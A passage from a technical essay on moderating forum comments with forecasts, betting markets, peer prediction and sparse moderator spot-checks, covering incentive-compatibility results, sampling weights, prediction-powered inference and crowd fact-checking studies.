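Chen and colleagues proved that a decision market can make honesty strictly the best policy for each forecast only if every option keeps some chance of being selected, whatever the forecasts are. If two experts disagree only about an option that the organiser will never pick, they expect the same payments, so no formula can give both of them a reason to tell the truth. When every option has a chance, dividing each score by that chance makes honesty strictly the best policy. Forecasters don't need to know the exact chances, only that none is zero.

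Their analogy, which is almost exactly the spot-check problem, is an overwhelmed teaching assistant who has time to grade only one question on each test. Students will neglect any question they think is unlikely to count, unless every question has some chance of being graded and the less likely ones carry more weight if graded.

The lower the smallest chance of a comment being checked, the more the organiser might have to pay. Suppose a site will check one of 100 comments, and the most it could owe on any of them before the correction is $1. If it has $200 to spend, each comment must have at least a 1 in 200 chance of being checked. Giving all 100 comments that minimum uses half of the total probability, and the site can give the other half to whichever comment it most wants the moderator to see.

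Random selection is awkward for a company choosing investments, because it will sometimes have to pick the worse one. *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, an earlier paper by Chen, Kash and colleagues, uses the example of a manager hiring one of two developers and concedes that nobody would believe a promise to sometimes hire the slower one. Random selection is much easier for a forum, because the moderator can judge a comment that the site has already hidden. The site can therefore act on every forecast as usual and randomise only which comments the moderator checks.

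Randomness isn't always needed. *Eliciting Social Knowledge for Creditworthiness Assessment* (2021) covers the case where everyone reports at the same time, without seeing the other reports. Nobody can then be sure which decision will follow, and under some technical conditions this uncertainty has the same effect as a random choice. This wouldn't help in a market, where people trade one after another and can see the price.

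### Votes as bets

In Buterin's 2015 design, votes are bets on a panel's verdict. A comment's author must place the first bet, which works as a security deposit. Anyone can bet against it, and anyone else can back it. The panel reviews 1% of comments and could give each a score instead of a yes or no. Buterin also considered having a panel review every comment, with only a few members looking at each one, but enough to make collusion with bettors impractical.

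Another of his variants makes the chance or size of a review depend on the amount of betting, so the panel focuses on the comments with the most money at stake. This brings back the distortion described above. If bad comments attract more bets, the price will drift towards the verdict on heavily traded comments. People can also make a review more likely by trading more. The site would again need to divide payments by the chance of review.

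The amounts are small. Buterin later suggested that authors might bet about 50 cents per post. If 1% of posts are reviewed, a spammer who is certain to lose every reviewed bet expects to lose half a cent per post. Together, the people who downvote the post can expect to win only that half cent from the spammer.

In 2018 Buterin described a simpler version with a single moderator called Doug, though he thought Doug should be an organisation, partly because one person could secretly bet on his own verdicts. Upvotes and downvotes are bets at even odds, made in ether (ETH), Ethereum's currency. Doug can take a day or two to rule, and might have time to rule on fewer than 0.01% of posts. Everyone who bet on the other posts gets their money back. In the meantime, the software that displays the posts can hide any with more money bet against them than for them.

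The two sides rarely bet the same amount, so the system scales down the larger side's bets proportionally to match the smaller side's total. If people bet 40 ETH that Doug will approve a post and 30 ETH that he won't, only 30 ETH on each side is at risk. Each upvoter risks 0.75 ETH for every 1 ETH staked, and each downvoter risks the full amount. If Doug approves the post, an upvoter who staked 1 ETH gets it back plus 0.75 ETH.

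A bet at even odds shows only whether the bettor thinks the chance is above or below 50%. An upvote has an expected profit of $2p-1$ per unit at risk, where $p$ is the chance that Doug approves, which is positive when $p$ is above one half. Someone who thinks the chance is 51% and someone who thinks it is 99% can both make the same bet. The 40 and 30 ETH don't imply a probability of 4/7, because those amounts depend on how much money each person has and is willing to risk.

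This may be all a site needs if hiding a good post and showing a bad one are equally harmful. A site that wants to be 80% sure before it hides anything could change the odds, so that a downvoter risks 4 ETH to win 1. People would then expect to profit from downvoting only if they thought the chance of rejection was above 80%.

Even odds also give people no reason to bet early. Everyone on the same side gets the same terms when betting closes, so bettors do better to wait and see what others do. Early bets can attract imitators, who take part of the profit. If another 20 ETH of upvotes arrived in the example, each upvoter would have only 0.5 ETH at risk per 1 ETH staked, and could win only 0.5 ETH. This is a serious flaw in a scheme meant mainly to work faster than ordinary voting.

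Buterin recognised the problem and suggested an automated market maker, a program that always quotes a price, because it rewards people for trading first. But somebody has to fund it for every post. As a compromise, he proposed starting with bets at slightly worse than even odds, such as risking 1.2 to win 1, and using the difference to fund a market maker once enough money had come in. At those odds, people who put the chance of either outcome between about 45% and 55% have no reason to bet.

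The refunds also keep returns low. At a 0.01% review rate, someone certain of Doug's verdict earns an expected 0.01% on money that the system holds for a day or two. That is roughly 2–4% a year if they bet continuously, before transaction fees or mistakes. A higher review rate or larger payouts on the posts Doug reviews would increase these returns.

### A market maker with a limited loss

The standard automated market maker for this purpose comes from *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation* (Hanson, 2007). The market starts with a probability, which anyone can change at any time. Each person earns the score of their new probability minus the score of the one they replaced, so they gain by improving the forecast and lose by making it worse.

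With the logarithmic rule, someone who moves the probability of "hide" from $r_0$ to $r_1$ receives

$$b\ln\frac{r_1}{r_0}\ \text{ if the moderator hides the comment,}\qquad b\ln\frac{1-r_1}{1-r_0}\ \text{ if they keep it.}$$

A negative number is a loss. The sponsor chooses $b$, which sets how much money it takes to move the price.

Let $b$ be $10 and the opening probability 50%. Ana thinks the chance is 80% and moves the market there. Ben then moves it to 70%.

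| | Moderator hides the comment | Moderator keeps it |
|---|---|---|
| Ana, 50% to 80% | +$4.70 | −$9.16 |
| Ben, 80% to 70% | −$1.34 | +$4.05 |
| Sponsor | −$3.36 | +$5.11 |

If Ana is right about the 80%, her expected profit is $1.93. Most sites would present her trade as a purchase of shares that pay $1 each if the moderator hides the comment. She would buy 13.86 of them for $9.16, at an average price of 66 cents, while the market price rose from 50 to 80 cents. In general, if the market maker has sold $h$ "hide" shares and $k$ "keep" shares, the price of a "hide" share is

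$$\frac{e^{h/b}}{e^{h/b}+e^{k/b}}.$$

The sponsor's profit or loss depends only on the opening and final probabilities, because the gains and losses in between cancel out. A hundred traders therefore cost the sponsor no more than one trader who moves the market to the same final probability. The sponsor loses most when the market ends with a probability of 100% on the correct outcome. If the opening probability was 50%, that loss is $b\ln 2$, or $6.93 when $b$ is $10.

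This design fixes both weaknesses of even odds, because the price is a real probability and the first person to correct it collects the profit. It also works with very few traders, which is normal for a single comment. Hanson's *Combinatorial Information Market Design* explains that the market becomes an ordinary scoring rule when one person takes part and an automated market maker when many do. His 2007 paper points to the Hollywood Stock Exchange, where automated market makers supported trading in thousands of films and film stars.

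Honest trading is guaranteed to be the best strategy only for people who consider one trade at a time. Someone who plans to trade twice may earn more by first pushing the price the wrong way, waiting for others to follow, and then correcting it.

Rare checks affect this market in the same way as they affect individual forecasters. If the sponsor refunds all trades on unchecked comments and the moderator checks 1%, Ana's expected profit falls from $1.93 to two cents. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2021) describes a version without refunds. A winning share pays $1 divided by the chance of a check, and every other share pays nothing. The table compares the options for someone who pays 60 cents for a "hide" share and believes the chance of a "hide" verdict is 80%.

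| Design, at a 1% checking rate | No check (99%) | Check, moderator hides (0.8%) | Check, moderator keeps (0.2%) | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund without a check | $0 | +$0.40 | −$0.60 | $0.002 |
| Refund, with amounts 100 times larger | $0 | +$40 | −$60 | $0.20 |
| No refund, winning share pays $100 | −$0.60 | +$99.40 | −$0.60 | $0.20 |

The last two have the same expected profit as a market in which the moderator checks everything. In the version without refunds, nobody can lose more than they paid, so the site never has to collect a debt. But each share loses 99.2% of the time, even for a trader whose beliefs are correct. Regular traders with hundreds of positions could probably tolerate that, but casual users probably couldn't.

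### A model that sets the opening odds

For a forum with 10,000 comments a month, running a market with $b$ at $10 on every comment could cost $69,300 a month in subsidies if the moderator judged them all. If the moderator judged only 1% of comments and payments were 100 times larger, the maximum would still be $69,300, because each of the 100 judged comments could cost $693. Few forums would pay close to that much to moderate comments.

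Dai's idea of letting a model set the opening odds reduces this cost, because people then earn money only where they improve on the model. In Hanson's analysis, the sponsor's expected cost is lowest when the market opens at the sponsor's own best estimate. If the model gives a 95% chance that the moderator would keep a comment, and the moderator keeps it, traders can earn at most 51 cents at $b=\$10$. If the moderator hides it, they can earn up to $30. If the model is calibrated, the most that traders can earn averages $1.99 per comment, compared with $6.93 for markets that open at 50%.

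If the model is overconfident, much of the saving is lost. For example, if the moderator would keep only 85% of the comments that the model gives a 95% chance of being kept, the average maximum rises to $4.93. Traders earn the extra money by correcting the model's mistakes.

Another part of Dai's design, sending the most disputed comments to the moderator, conflicts with the results on honest forecasting. It uses the moderator's time sensibly, but it lets the trades themselves affect which comments are checked. The theory of decision markets suggests a fairly simple fix. The forum could give disputed comments a 20% chance of review and the others a 0.5% chance, then pay 5 times the basic amount on reviewed comments from the first group and 200 times on those from the second.

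In reply to Dai, Christiano suggested using traders' disagreements to pay for the reviews. Suppose one trader will pay 90 cents for a share that pays $1 if the moderator hides a comment, and another will sell the same share for 40 cents. The forum can buy from one, sell to the other and keep 50 cents whatever the verdict. If a review costs $2 of the moderator's time, four such trades cover it. One commenter objected that this works only if several people notice the same comment. The scheme also misses comments that all the traders misjudge in the same way, so a forum would still need some random checks. Deep Funding, a later project connected with Ethereum, used models and markets to predict a jury's decisions.

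### Paying people to agree with each other

Forecasters could also earn money by agreeing with each other. They could then be paid for every item without extra work for the moderator. Economists call such schemes peer prediction. Many of them have an equilibrium in which everyone works carefully and reports honestly because each person expects the others to do so. But they all also have equilibria in which nobody does any work.

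*Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) studies this problem for students who grade each other's essays. A student can see an essay's length and formatting at a glance. If all the graders go by length, they will agree without reading anything. A scheme that uses only their reports can't distinguish agreement about quality from agreement about length. The paper proves that for any general-purpose scheme of this kind, there are situations in which every grader would be better off if they all used the information they could get at a glance.

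Having a trusted grader check some of the work helps. But Gao and colleagues found that an organiser needs fewer of these checks if it stops paying people for agreeing with each other and instead pays a fixed amount for unchecked work. Under mild conditions, this holds for every general-purpose peer-prediction scheme they knew of.

In a made-up example, students predict which of two grades a teacher would give each essay. Grading an essay carefully takes effort that a student values at $1, and it gives the right answer 90% of the time. Going by length is right half the time. The organiser pays $10 for each match with the teacher's grade on the essays the teacher checks, so careful grading earns an average of $4 more per checked essay than going by length. Careful grading is therefore worth the effort if the teacher checks at least 25% of the essays.

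Suppose the organiser also pays students $10 for each unchecked essay on which two of them agree. If everyone else grades by length, a student who starts reading the essays will agree with them only half the time, and so loses an average of $5 per unchecked essay. Reading is then worthwhile only if the teacher checks at least 67% of the essays. The students could agree to start reading together, but two careful graders agree only 82% of the time, while two who grade by length always agree. Switching together makes them better off only if the teacher checks more than 48%. Paying for agreement weakens the incentive to read that the checks create, so the organiser needs more checks.

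The model assumes that rewards cost the organiser nothing, as with course grades or badges, and that the chance of a check doesn't depend on what the graders report. *Report-Sensitive Spot-Checking in Peer-Grading Systems* (Zarkoob, Fu and Leyton-Brown, 2019) drops the second assumption. In one of its examples, 80% of assignments are good, students and teaching assistants are right 90% of the time, and the reward for a match is worth 25 times the effort. With a fixed chance of a check, the teaching assistants have to grade half of the assignments.

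A lazy student in this example would call everything good and match the assistant 74% of the time. Under Zarkoob and colleagues' formulas, the assistant therefore checks about 10% of "good" reports and about 29% of "bad" ones. Students earn the reward only when a check confirms their grade, so a lazy student has about a 7.5% chance of a reward with either grade. A careful student has an 11.5% chance, which is just enough to justify the effort. With three students per assignment, the assistant's workload falls from 50% of assignments to 18%.

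Each student does best by reporting honestly, whatever the others do. This holds even though the checks depend on the reports, because the formulas account for that dependence. An organiser that just checked surprising reports more often could not guarantee this. The formulas require the organiser to know how common good work is and how accurate the graders are, and the paper covers only the case of two possible grades.

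Xu and colleagues replied that Gao and colleagues' result depends on three assumptions: graders are paid separately for each task, the reward is a fixed size, and everyone who avoids the work sees exactly the same low-effort signal. The second assumption is especially important for sites that pay money, because they can make up for fewer checks with larger rewards.

They also simulated 50 workers who each did 50 tasks and were paid according to how many colleagues they outscored. At a moderate level of effort, two simple ways of paying for agreement motivated workers better than checking 60% of the tasks. Several methods that were more complicated did slightly worse than checking 50%. When everyone made little effort, peer prediction did badly because each worker's score depended on the noise in other workers' answers.

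These simulations don't resolve the objection about easily obtained information. The simulated workers always reported what they saw, and those who made no effort answered at random, so they had nothing to coordinate on. Xu and colleagues accepted that easily obtained signals could still be a very strong objection in many real settings. Online comments have many such signals, including the author's reputation, the current score and the tone of the first sentence. Forecasters paid for agreeing with each other would also follow the majority on questions where it reliably differs from the moderator, a weakness shared with Dawid–Skene aggregation.

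Paying people to agree with someone is safer when that person has a reason to be accurate. Gao and colleagues describe a scheme by Luca de Alfaro and others that arranges student graders in layers. The teacher checks the top layer, and payments in each lower layer depend on peer prediction. Honest grading is then the only equilibrium, provided the checks on the top layer are strong enough and every student knows which layer they are in. A forum could check a few dozen regular forecasters against the moderator and use their forecasts to pay everyone else. But carelessness at the top would spread to every layer below.

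## How many decisions must the moderator make, and on which items?

A forum whose moderator reviews 100 of its 10,000 monthly comments may use those decisions to train its model, determine what to pay its forecasters and measure the accuracy of its predictions. Each use requires a different number of decisions, and often different comments.

The number of verdicts needed for training depends on how much the model has to learn. Learning a few weights for groups of users might take only a few hundred verdicts, while the *Venire* and *MoMoE* models each learned from roughly 3,000 to 8,000 comments. A verdict on obvious spam adds almost no information, so it makes sense to pick comments whose predicted probability is close to 50%.

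In theory, paying forecasters requires no minimum number of moderator decisions, because larger payments can make up for rarer checks. But the forum will also want to know which forecasters are worth keeping, and individual scores depend heavily on luck. It takes about 30 checked forecasts before the gap in score between someone who rightly puts 80% on each verdict and someone who always answers 50% reaches two standard errors. If the moderator checks 1% of comments, one person would have to make about 3,000 forecasts to have 30 checked, though each verdict can score everyone who made a forecast on that comment.

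To measure accuracy, the sample has to represent all the comments. The number of verdicts needed depends on how precise the forum wants the estimate to be, and very little on how many comments it has.

### When most raters may be hostile

Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar (2016) proved in *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents* that when many raters are careless or dishonest, the amount of work a manager must do doesn't grow with the number of items. The manager corresponds to the trusted moderator.

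In their setting, a fraction $\alpha$ of the raters are reliable, but nobody knows which ones. The rest know exactly how the reliable raters behave, and can collude and give any ratings they like. The manager wants to find the best fraction $\beta$ of the items, and accepts a list whose average quality, on a scale from 0 to 1, is at most about $\epsilon$ below that of the best items.

Reliable raters can be harsher or more lenient than the manager. But if the manager thinks one item is clearly better than another, reliable raters must also rate it higher on average. Their errors must be independent. The organiser assigns items to raters at random. The manager rates last, so dishonest raters can't react to the manager's choices.

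The algorithm has two steps:

1. It works out which items each rater would put in the top fraction $\beta$, including items that the rater never saw.
2. The manager rates a few random items, and the algorithm keeps the raters whose top items did best.

The difficulty in the first step is that each person rates so few items that two raters will seldom have any in common. The algorithm therefore fills in the whole table of raters and items at once. Let $A_{ij}$ be rater $i$'s rating of item $j$, or 0 if there is none, and let $M_{ij}$ be the algorithm's estimate, from 0 to 1, of whether item $j$ is among rater $i$'s top items. With $n$ raters and $m$ items, it solves

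$$\max_M \sum_{i,j} A_{ij}M_{ij}\quad\text{subject to}\quad 0\le M_{ij}\le 1,\quad \sum_j M_{ij}\le \beta m,\quad \|M\|_*\le \frac{2}{\alpha\epsilon}\sqrt{\alpha\beta nm}.$$

The limit on each row's sum gives every rater the same number of top items, so a spammer can't gain influence by giving full marks to half the items. The last constraint limits the table's nuclear norm, the sum of its singular values. This is a workable substitute for limiting its rank, which is roughly the number of independent patterns in its rows. This approach, called low-rank matrix completion, suits reliable raters because they have nearly the same top items, so a table with few patterns can represent them well.

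In the second step, the algorithm scores each row using the manager's ratings. It averages the best-scoring fraction $\alpha$ of the rows and turns the average into a definite list. The manager needs to give only a few ratings because the reliable raters form one large group, and there can be at most $1/\alpha$ separate groups of that size. If a fifth of the raters are reliable, the manager is in effect choosing between at most five groups.

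When fewer than half of the raters are reliable, the manager has to rate some comments. For example, 40 of 100 raters might be honest while another 40 copy their pattern of ratings with the comments shuffled, so that they praise some of the spam as consistently as the honest raters praise good comments. Nothing in their ratings shows which group is honest, so only the manager's own ratings can settle it, much as a verdict settles which of two Dawid–Skene solutions is right.

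The theorem gives a 99% chance of success if each rater rates on the order of $1/(\beta\alpha^3\epsilon^4)$ items and the manager rates on the order of $\log(1/\alpha\beta\epsilon)/(\beta\epsilon^2)$. Without the constants and logarithms, and with $\beta$ at 0.1, the bounds come to:

| Reliable raters ($\alpha$) | Tolerance ($\epsilon$) | Ratings by the manager | Ratings by each rater |
|---|---|---|---|
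| 50% | 0.1 | 1,000 | 800,000 |
| 50% | 0.2 | 250 | 50,000 |
| 10% | 0.1 | 1,000 | 100,000,000 |

The manager has to rate about 1,000 random items because it takes about 100 ratings to estimate an average to within 0.1, and only one random item in ten belongs to any proposed list of the top tenth. At two minutes each, 1,000 ratings would take 33 hours, whether the site had 10,000 comments or 10 million. Including the logarithm would multiply these figures by about five, and the unknown constant could raise them further.

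The figure for raters is impractical, because nobody will rate 800,000 comments and a forum with 10,000 doesn't have that many. Steinhardt and colleagues thought this bound was probably far from the best possible. They hoped for something closer to $\log(1/\alpha)/(\min(\alpha,\beta)\,\epsilon^2)$, which would be about 700 here, but didn't prove it. The manager's bound is much tighter, and they showed that no method can do substantially better when $\alpha$ is no larger than $\beta$.

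The result therefore shows that a little trusted judgment can overcome a hostile majority in principle, but not that 1,000 verdicts and ordinary levels of voting are enough. Real users also choose what they vote on, which breaks the assumption of random assignment and lets a group concentrate on a few comments. Reliable raters have to be fairly accurate too. If they match the manager's yes-or-no judgment only 60% of the time, the guaranteed limit on the shortfall is three times as large as when their ratings match on average. Returning to the original limit would take nine times as many ratings from the manager and 81 times as many from each rater.

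*A Data Prism* (Meister and Valiant, 2017) studies the case where each person rates very few items but the number of people is enormous. If reliable raters make no mistakes and everyone rates 10 random items, it is enough for just over 1 in 1,024 raters to be reliable. But the number of raters has to exceed the number of items raised to the tenth power, which is $10^{40}$ people for 10,000 comments. The number of trusted verdicts needed doesn't grow with the number of items, but for the paper's fast algorithm, with a 10% error rate, it is around 10 million, ignoring logarithmic factors. A slower method needs only a few hundred.

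### Starting from one trusted rater

*Who Moderates the Moderators?* (Ghosh, Kale and McAfee, 2011) requires far less from the trusted party because it assumes much more about everyone else. In its model, each comment is either good or abusive, and each user has a fixed probability of rating any comment correctly. The site must be able to identify one user who is right more than half the time, but it doesn't need to know that user's exact accuracy.

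Their algorithm divides the comments into the two groups that best explain which comments receive similar ratings from the same users. It computes this division from the top eigenvector of $UU^\top$, where $U$ is the table of ratings, with +1 for good and −1 for bad. It then uses the trusted user's ratings to determine which group is abusive, since the eigenvector doesn't show this.

If the trusted user rates every comment and is right with probability $\tfrac12+\gamma$, the proof requires more than $(2/\gamma^2)\ln(4/\eta)$ comments, where $\eta$ is the acceptable chance of failure. With $\eta$ at 5%, that is 55 comments for someone who is right 90% of the time and 877 for someone right 60% of the time. The proof requires about 50% more comments when people rate only some of them. The other users must also be numerous and informative enough.

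The trusted user has to settle only one yes-or-no question, which is why 55 ratings can be enough. This also makes the method fragile, because if users divide mainly over politics and the moderator cares about rudeness, both answers are wrong. The method would still work if most users liked jokes that the moderator hides, because the trusted user would reverse the labels.

Colluders can do more damage here than in Steinhardt and colleagues' setting. If the honest users in a group of 1,000 are right 75% of the time, 10 colluders raise the bound on the error rate by up to 4 percentage points, and 50 raise it by 21. In simulations with 1,000 users and 5,000 comments, where each user rated about 5% of the comments on average, errors fell to zero once users were right roughly 77% of the time. The simulated users followed the model's assumptions, so this result supports the mathematics more than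 the method's use on a real forum.

### How many checks measure accuracy?

Suppose a forum has the moderator check its decisions on 400 random comments, and the moderator agrees with 90% of them. The standard error is $\sqrt{0.9\times0.1/400}=0.015$, so the 95% margin of error is about 3 percentage points. Cutting the margin to one point would take about 3,500 checks.

Overall agreement can be misleading. If only 2% of comments deserve removal, a forum that never removes anything agrees with the moderator 98% of the time. The 400 checks would include only about eight comments that deserve removal. If the forum had caught six of them, the share it catches across all comments that deserve removal could plausibly be anywhere from 41% to 93%. To measure a catch rate of 75% to within five points, the forum would need about 290 such comments. Finding them by random checks would take around 14,400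 verdicts, or 480 hours of the moderator's time.

### Sending the moderator the difficult comments

The usual approach is to check some comments more often than others. If the aim is to correct mistakes, the moderator should see the comments that the forum is most likely to have got wrong. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026) describes a system that trains a second model to judge when a language model's moderation decision is unreliable enough to justify human review.

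But verdicts on disputed comments can't be treated as a random sample. If the moderator agrees with the forum on 60% of the most disputed comments, the forum's overall accuracy is probably much higher. The forum can correct for this by giving every comment a known chance of being checked and weighting each verdict by one divided by that chance. Every comment's chance must be above zero, because weighting can't account for comments that could never be checked. Selective checks also distort forecasters' incentives, which need the same correction.

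The simplest version is stratified sampling, in which the forum divides comments into groups and takes a random sample from each. In this example, a model labels 500 of 10,000 comments as risky, and the moderator checks 200 of those and 200 of the other 9,500.

| Group | Comments | Deserve removal | Checks | Expected to be found | Comments each check represents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky | 500 | 150 | 200 | 60 | 2.5 |
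| Other | 9,500 | 50 | 200 | 1 | 47.5 |

The moderator can expect to find about 61 bad comments instead of 8. Without weights, the forum would estimate that 15% of its comments deserve removal. With weights, it would estimate $60\times2.5+1\times47.5$, or about 198 bad comments, which is close to the true 200.

That estimate still depends heavily on the one bad comment found in the larger group. There is a 35% chance that the moderator finds none there, in which case the estimate drops to about 150. Moving 100 checks from the risky group to the larger one, which would then get 300, would lower the standard error of the count from about 50 comments with the even split to 44. A simple random sample would give a standard error of about 69. Checking mostly risky comments gives the model more examples of bad comments to learn from, but it is a poor way to find the ones the model misses.

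Pinterest uses a more elaborate version every day. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) estimates the share of views that go to rule-breaking content. The chance of sampling a post is proportional to its views times a model's risk score, and the estimate corrects for these unequal chances. Across three policy areas, the risk scores raised the share of violations in the sample by a factor of 6 to 11 for the same number of labels.

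In their simulation, using the risk scores to sample posts made confidence intervals about 46% narrower. Raising the scores to the fourth power, which concentrates the sample even more on risky posts, made the intervals 2.9 times as wide as the plain scores did, because a few posts with huge weights dominated the result. A worse risk model also widened the intervals but didn't bias the estimate.

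Pinterest's labels come from a language model that human experts check, and correcting for sampling can't remove the model's mistakes. Dobi and colleagues point out that false alarms matter most when violations are rare. If 0.1% of views go to bad content, and the labeller wrongly flags 0.1% of the good content, about half of the apparent violations are false. A human moderator's occasional mistakes would cause the same problem.

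### Using predictions to save verdicts

The forum also has predictions for the thousands of comments that the moderator never sees. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) introduced a way to use them without trusting them. Let $f$ be a prediction and $Y$ a verdict, with $N$ predictions and $n$ random verdicts. The estimate of the average verdict is

$$\hat\theta=\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N} f_j+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}(Y_i-f_i).$$

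The first term is the average prediction over all the comments, and the second corrects it by the average error on the checked ones. If the model's predictions average 5% over all comments and 5.5% over the checked ones, and the moderator removes 4.5% of the checked ones, the estimate is $5-1=4\%$. This is lower than the moderator's 4.5% because the checked comments happened to be slightly riskier than the rest.

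*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026) gives a rule of thumb for how many verdicts are needed. When predictions far outnumber verdicts, the number needed falls by a fraction of about $R^2$, the squared correlation between predictions and verdicts, so an $R^2$ of 0.5 halves it.

High accuracy doesn't guarantee a high $R^2$. If 2% of comments deserve removal, a model that catches 75% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the others is right 98.5% of the time. Under Chen and colleagues' formulas, its $R^2$ is only 0.44, so a forum that would need 400 verdicts without the model still needs about 220 with it. If half of all comments deserved removal, a model that was right 98.5% of the time on both good and bad comments would have an $R^2$ of 0.94. The forum would then need only 24 verdicts under the formulas, but these would probably include none of the model's mistakes,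 so a careful forum would check more.

The original method can do worse than ignoring the predictions if they are inaccurate enough. *PPI++* (2023) fixes this by choosing how much weight to give them. In the example with 2% bad comments, the best weight is about 0.6. Without this adjustment, the forum would need about 300 verdicts instead of 220.

A forum shouldn't measure a model's errors on the same verdicts that trained it, because the model will look too accurate. Setting some verdicts aside for testing leaves fewer for training. *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Zrnic and Candès, 2023) describes a way to use every verdict for both. The forum trains a model on, say, nine tenths of the verdicts, tests it on the rest, and repeats this until every verdict has been used for testing. They found that this gave more precise and more stable results than a single split.

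Recent work applies these methods to medicine and to the evaluation of AI systems, where expert judgments are expensive. Chen and colleagues' examples include blood pressure measurements and images of skin. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, considers a study that would need 200 ratings if it used only experts. With a language-model judge whose $R^2$ is 0.7, 65 expert ratings and 2,000 model ratings give the same precision. The study would still need at least 60 expert ratings, however many model ratings it used.

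Kim also calculated how many human ratings an evaluator saves by checking more often where the model is less reliable. The largest saving was 12.9%, when the model's $R^2$ was 0.8 on one type of item and 0.1 on the other. With values of 0.6 and 0.3, the saving was barely 2%. Improving the predictor will often save more verdicts than choosing items cleverly.

A related approach estimates how often an AI judge wrongly passes or fails an answer, then corrects its results on a larger set. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) does this with a small sample labelled by people while controlling the risk of a false conclusion. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) found that a corrected judge can be more precise than human ratings alone, particularly when about half of the answers are good. But *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proved that if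 the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no correction can reduce the number of true labels needed by more than half, and it found even smaller savings in practice.

### Dividing the budget

Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, worked out how to divide money between cheap predictions and expensive verdicts. If a prediction costs $c_g$, a verdict costs $c_h$, the verdicts have variance $V$ and the predictions have mean squared error $E$, the best share of items to send to the expensive judge is

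$$p=\sqrt{\frac{c_g}{c_h}\cdot\frac{E}{V-E}}.$$

Suppose a verdict costs $2, a prediction costs one cent, the moderator hides half of a forum's comments, and the model is wrong on 10%. Under the formula, the moderator should judge about 6% of the comments the model predicts, so $200 buys about 1,600 predictions and 92 verdicts. Together they estimate the share of comments that deserve hiding as precisely as about 210 verdicts would alone. If the moderator hid only 2% and the model was wrong on 2%, $E$ would be slightly larger than $V$, and the forum should spend everything on verdicts.

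The rule for choosing individual items is to check each one with a probability proportional to the square root of its expected squared error. A comment with a 50% chance of being hidden should be about five times as likely to be checked as one with a 99% chance. This is a much milder preference than sending the moderator only disputed comments. In a test on comparisons between GPT-4 and Claude 2.1, the method reached its target precision with about 40% of the usual budget, although the expensive judge in that test was an AI model. On two of the datasets, choosing items by difficulty was only slightly better than choosing them at random, partly because the difficulty estimates weren't very good.

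These formulas are about measuring an average. In the discussion of Dai's post, Christiano was thinking mainly about incentives when he wrote that he saw no lower limit on the number of real decisions a scheme needs. A moderator who charged a huge sum for each decision might have to make only a few. One commenter doubted that any solution could avoid a lot more checking by trusted people, and another suspected that even 100 to 1,000 decisions might be too few.

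Christiano's argument seems right for payments, but it is less convincing for training and measurement. Forecasters have to learn the moderator's standards from past verdicts or a written policy. The forum also needs to know how well the scheme is working. If three verdicts all match the predictions, the true error rate could still be as high as 63%.

Gooen argued in *Prediction evaluations may be best when minimally novel* that evaluators can put fairly little work into each verdict. The evaluator reads the information that forecasters gather and share in their comments. If the forecasts are calibrated, further research by the evaluator will, on average, move the verdict up as much as down, which adds risk for forecasters without changing the verdict they should expect. The evaluator's main job is therefore to check that the forecasts are calibrated, using roughly the information the forecasters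 had, and most of the research budget can go to the forecasters.

Gooen accepted that calibration can't be taken for granted and that an evaluator's research may be useful for other reasons. The first concession weakens the argument considerably. If every forecaster has missed the same flaw in a research paper, an evaluator who relies on their comments will probably miss it too, and the forecasts will look accurate. An organisation could guard against this by keeping most evaluations short and choosing a few at random for independent research, such as the 40-hour reviews Gooen suggested in 2018.

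## How closely do ordinary users' judgments match expert verdicts?

A handful of ordinary people who first search for evidence can predict a journalist's rating of a news article about as well as another journalist can. Crowds do worse when they read only headlines or when the news is very recent. Most of the evidence comes from fact-checking, where researchers can give the same articles to amateurs and professionals. The amateurs gave their own opinions and earned nothing extra for agreeing with the professionals.

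### Three fact-checking experiments

Allen, Arechar and colleagues (*Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds*, 2021) used 207 articles that Facebook's algorithms had flagged for possible fact-checking. They recruited 1,128 Americans through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Each person rated the accuracy of 20 articles from only the headline and opening lines, taking about 36 seconds per article. Three professional fact-checkers researched every article for up to half an hour.

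The three professionals often disagreed. The accuracy scores they gave articles had an average correlation of 0.62 with each other, where 1 would be a perfect match. When they had to label each article true, misleading, false or impossible to tell, all three chose the same label for only 49%. A crowd's agreement with the professionals should be judged against these figures, because a crowd can't reasonably be expected to match the professionals more closely than they match each other.

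The average score from eight people in a politically balanced group, who also saw the publisher's name, correlated at 0.58 with the fact-checkers' average. With 22 people, the correlation was 0.66. Allen and colleagues concluded that a small crowd could match professional fact-checkers, for about 90 cents per article with ten raters.

But Resnick, Alfayez and colleagues (2021), in *Searching For or Reviewing Evidence Improves Crowdworkers' Misinformation Judgments*, pointed out that this comparison favours the crowd. Allen and colleagues compared the crowd with the average of three fact-checkers, but compared each fact-checker with only one other. An average is easier to predict because individual quirks partly cancel out. If the experts' scores are equally spread out, the two correlations are related by

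$$r_{\text{average}} = r_{\text{one}}\sqrt{\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}},$$

where $n$ is the number of experts and $\rho$ is their average correlation with each other. With three experts and $\rho$ at 0.62, the square root is 1.16. The crowd's 0.66 therefore corresponds to about 0.57 against a single fact-checker, which is slightly worse than the 0.62 that another fact-checker achieves. Resnick and colleagues found the same pattern in data from the original paper's appendix.

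In *Moderating with the Mob*, Godel, Sanderson and colleagues (2021) tested crowds on much newer stories. Every day for 39 days, they took the most popular recent article from each of three groups of low-quality news sites: left-leaning, right-leaning and without a clear slant. About 90 Americans and six fact-checkers judged each full article within 72 hours of publication. The researchers treated the fact-checkers' most common answer as correct.

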